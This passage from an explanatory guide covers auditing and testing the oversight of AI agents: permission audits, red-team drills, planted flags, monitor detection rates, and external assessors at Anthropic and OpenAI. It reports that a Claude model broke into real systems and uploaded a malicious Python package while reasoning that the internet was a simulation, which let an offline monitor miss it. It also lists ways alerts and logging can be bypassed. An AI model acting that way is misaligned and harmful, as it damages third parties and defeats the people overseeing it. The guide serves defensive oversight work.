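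2. **Connect every account to a person.** One person may have three accounts. Agents, scheduled programs and access keys also need an owner. An account that belongs to nobody may be a leftover, or it may be an invented employee.
3. **Expand the groups.** A group can belong to another group and receive its permissions, so the auditor follows each chain to its end.
4. **Add what each person could obtain alone.** Anyone who can change a group's membership, edit a role, reset a colleague's login or read a stored password gets the resulting permissions added to their list. The program repeats this until a round adds nothing new, since one power can lead to another.
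5. **List everyone who holds a forbidden pair.** The same program can then run the check on how many people a harmful act requires.
6. **Fix each finding and export again.** If a pair has to stay for now, the auditor records the reason, an end date and the person who will watch it.

An invented audit of the shop shows why the third and fourth steps matter.

| Account | What the export lists | What expansion adds | Result |
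|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Reviewer; member of "On-call" | "On-call" belongs to "Operations", which can delete stored transcripts | Can dismiss an alert and delete the evidence |
| Femi | Detection engineer; helps with password resets on Fridays | Can reset Greta's password and register a new security key for her | Can write a detector change and approve it |
| Marta's agent | May edit the scripts folder | A script in that folder runs every night with Oskar's permissions | Can delete records |
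| Ruth | Access administrator | Nothing, because every grant needs a second approver | No forbidden pair |

Nobody at the shop decided to give Ines, Femi or the agent these powers. Ruth has the most dangerous job of the four, but her result shows the fewest problems because the software already limits what she can do alone.

An export shows access at only one moment, so December's list would miss a role that Ruth held for a single evening in October. The auditor should start with the previous export, apply every logged grant and removal in order, and check for forbidden pairs after each change. This also tests the log, because if the result doesn't match the new export, somebody changed access without leaving a record.

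### Drills that try to break the rules

The audit shows only what the settings should allow, so a tester runs a drill to see what happens when someone attempts a prohibited action, such as deleting records. The owner authorises the tester in writing for certain dates and actions, and the auditor keeps a copy. Only these three people know about the drill. The tester uses the real system, since a test copy may have different settings, but works only on invented records in case the deletion succeeds.

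For each attempt, the team writes down whether the software blocked it and who noticed. One afternoon's results might look like this.

| The tester tries to | Blocked? | Who noticed? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a transcript with a reviewer's account | Yes | Nobody; the notice went to an employee who left in June |
| Close an alert about the tester's own agent | In the review tool, yes; through the tool's programming interface, no | Ines, the next day |
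| Read transcripts after emergency access has expired | New ones, yes; one that was already open stayed readable | Nobody |
| Stop the recorder on a test machine | No, as expected | The outside firm, after 50 minutes instead of ten |

The first attempt failed, but it revealed that nobody was watching, so a real intruder would have gone on to try something else unnoticed. The tester should repeat the attempts with an agent's account, which may have inherited permissions that no reviewer has.

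Drills also let a culprit claim that a real attempt was only a test. Anyone who catches a colleague deleting records and is told this should call the auditor. An authorisation counts only if it was given before the attempt. Until the auditor confirms the test, the response continues as it would for a real incident.

### Planted flags

A *planted flag* tests the whole path from the recorder to the investigator. The tester has an agent do something plainly wrong with invented data, such as sending forty fictional customers' addresses to an outside server that the shop secretly controls. The session then passes through the same software as any other. Placing an alert directly in Ines's queue would be easier, but it would test only how she handles the alert.

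Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way. Their software occasionally adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and notifies the screener afterwards. Ines should likewise know that some flags are planted but not which ones, and the tester should tell her soon after she decides. The flagged session should belong to an invented employee or a volunteer, so that no colleague comes under suspicion. Serious alerts are so rare at a small shop that most of them may be tests, and Ines could start to assume they all are. Two planted flags a month are probably enough.

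Developers publish much less about this path than about its first step. A 2026 fellowship report on *offline monitoring*, in which monitors read sessions after the agent has acted, reviewed disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI, the only companies it found that had published anything on the subject. Anthropic gives the share of staged attacks that its monitors flag, but not the share that gets through the later filters to a person. The closest it comes is a small test with five planted transcripts. The report concludes that outsiders cannot assess how well either company's monitoring works overall.

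Public documents about agents have a similar gap. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 of them, mostly research papers. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37, but the independence of whoever checks the agent's work was clearly visible in only four. The sample favoured detailed technical documents, so the gap may be wider in other documents. However, companies may also have controls they don't describe.

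A short calculation shows how much the missing figures matter. Anthropic's supervisor for coding sessions caught 91% of staged attacks in the test described earlier. Suppose the filter passes 80% of those on to a reviewer, and the reviewer escalates 90% of what arrives. The share of attacks that leads to an investigation is then

0.91 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.66.

So 34 attacks in 100 never lead to an investigation, although the monitor's published rate of 91% suggests only nine. If the monitor reads only a quarter of the sessions, just 16 attacks in 100 are investigated. When it reads them all, raising its rate from 91% to 99% would increase the share investigated from 66% to 71%, while raising the filter's rate from 80% to 95% would increase it to 78%. A company that measures only its monitor would probably spend its money on the monitor, even though improving the filter would help more.

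The 80% and the 90% are assumptions. The fellowship report recommends that companies replace such guesses with published figures:

- the share of model output that monitors read, for each type of use
- the share of staged attacks that reaches a human reviewer
- the share of those that the reviewer escalates
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also recommends that staged attacks resemble attacks a misaligned model might really attempt, because otherwise the second and third figures mean little. This is the hardest recommendation to follow. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. The live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably, but the offline monitors would have missed the case in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. The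 model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. A person writing a staged attack might never have thought of that. Past incidents, including the shop's own, should therefore go into the test set.

The shop can collect the same figures from its planted flags, but slowly. If 16 of a year's 24 planted flags lead to a case, the true rate could be anywhere from just under half to just over four fifths. Each failure is more useful than the average, because Femi can trace where that session stopped.

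### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

The shop's auditor answers to its owner, who may be content to hear good news. AI developers have the same problem with much higher stakes, and in 2026 two of them began letting outsiders work inside their companies.

The argument for this is that tests of a finished model miss too much. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that such tests cannot show whether a company's monitors cover every internal use, or how the company responds to worrying behaviour. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), by two Apollo researchers, lists claims that outsiders should test, including that monitors run wherever the developer uses agents, would detect an agent operating outside the developer's control, and can themselves be trusted.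 Even preparing for outside scrutiny can help, as when Anthropic found its fourth break-in while assembling transcripts for METR.

Until recently, the terms of external review were restrictive. METR's reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part, though it redacted nothing.

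In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Some of the table's details about this access come from Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news article that quotes the terms. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The table includes the two OpenAI agreements with the most detailed public terms, which appear in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Further terms come from quotations in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

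| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected evaluations and many past transcripts; OpenAI decides on anything more | At first, selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, and conversations with researchers |
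| Right to publish | Its own assessments, with no veto by Anthropic | Its own report, but no results on internal-only models | Two reports, but nothing based on staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
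| What the assessor may say about redactions | Whether it considers them justified | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

OpenAI can also request delays before publication. A short delay is reasonable when a report describes a gap in a monitor that is still running, because an agent or insider could exploit the gap. The delay needs a fixed limit, though, or a company could postpone an embarrassing report until people lose interest.

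Under one of the other two agreements, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's monitors may have missed. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a separate test of the monitors. Under the other agreement, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

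OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers consider the programme far short of that. Transluce also states that its access is not comparable. The programme does fall short of what Altman promised, but the pilots could still find something important, and Transluce will disclose which requests for further access OpenAI refused.

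### How much a company should be able to withhold

Companies have good reasons to limit what outsiders see and publish. Anthropic argues that some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. An assessor with access to several developers' secrets is also an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying and failing to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but considered both near-misses. METR restricts its own staff's access for the same reason. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy with six levels of confidentiality, under which only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

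In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how redaction terms work in practice, though it covers the pace of research rather than monitoring. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the October announcement describes. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so giving a reviewer deeper access doesn't necessarily give the public more to read. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four developers, stated that, except where noted, redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions.

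A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full November report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the missing information could speed up other developers. White conceded that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. In a reply with the same title, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but not for keeping it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

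Byrne has the better argument if the committee can keep the findings confidential. Redaction protects a company against competitors and thieves, and neither has to see a copy that goes to a trusted reader. Under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, that reader is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete findings. This helps guard against managers who want to suppress a result, but less so if the board agrees with them. At a minimum, an assessor should be able to state what kind of evidence is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it.

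A small company can get a modest version of this by hiring an outside accountant or security firm for two days a year. The auditor would review the log of openings, the permission exports and the drill results, then write to the owner about what it found and what it was refused access to. It would need read-only access to those records and very few transcripts.

### Five numbers for the owner

Between audits, the owner needs a few numbers that fit on one page. The auditor should calculate them each month, because everyone else on the list has an interest in how they look. The target values are judgements about what suits a company of the shop's size.

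| Measure | Aim for | What a bad value may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Detector changes and access grants made without a second approver | None | Somebody has found a way round the approval, or the software never enforced it |
| Closed alerts that someone later reopened | A few in every hundred | If many, reviewers dismiss too quickly; if none for months, nobody looks at dismissed alerts again |
| Transcript openings without a matching case | Under 5%, all explained | Staff are reading out of curiosity, or the case form is so slow that they skip it |
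| Emergency elevations | Two a month at most | A routine task lacks a proper permission |
| Time to notice missing logs, measured in drills | Ten minutes | The warning goes to someone who isn't there, and an agent could work unrecorded for that long |

To get the first number, the auditor has to compare the settings now in force with last month's and look for an approval for every difference. Counting only the changes that went through the approval software will always give zero.

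Totals should appear beside the percentages, since three reopened alerts out of 20 mean something different from three out of 800. None of the numbers should affect anyone's pay. If Ines earned a bonus for having few alerts reopened, the easiest way to get it would be to persuade colleagues not to reopen alerts she had wrongly closed.
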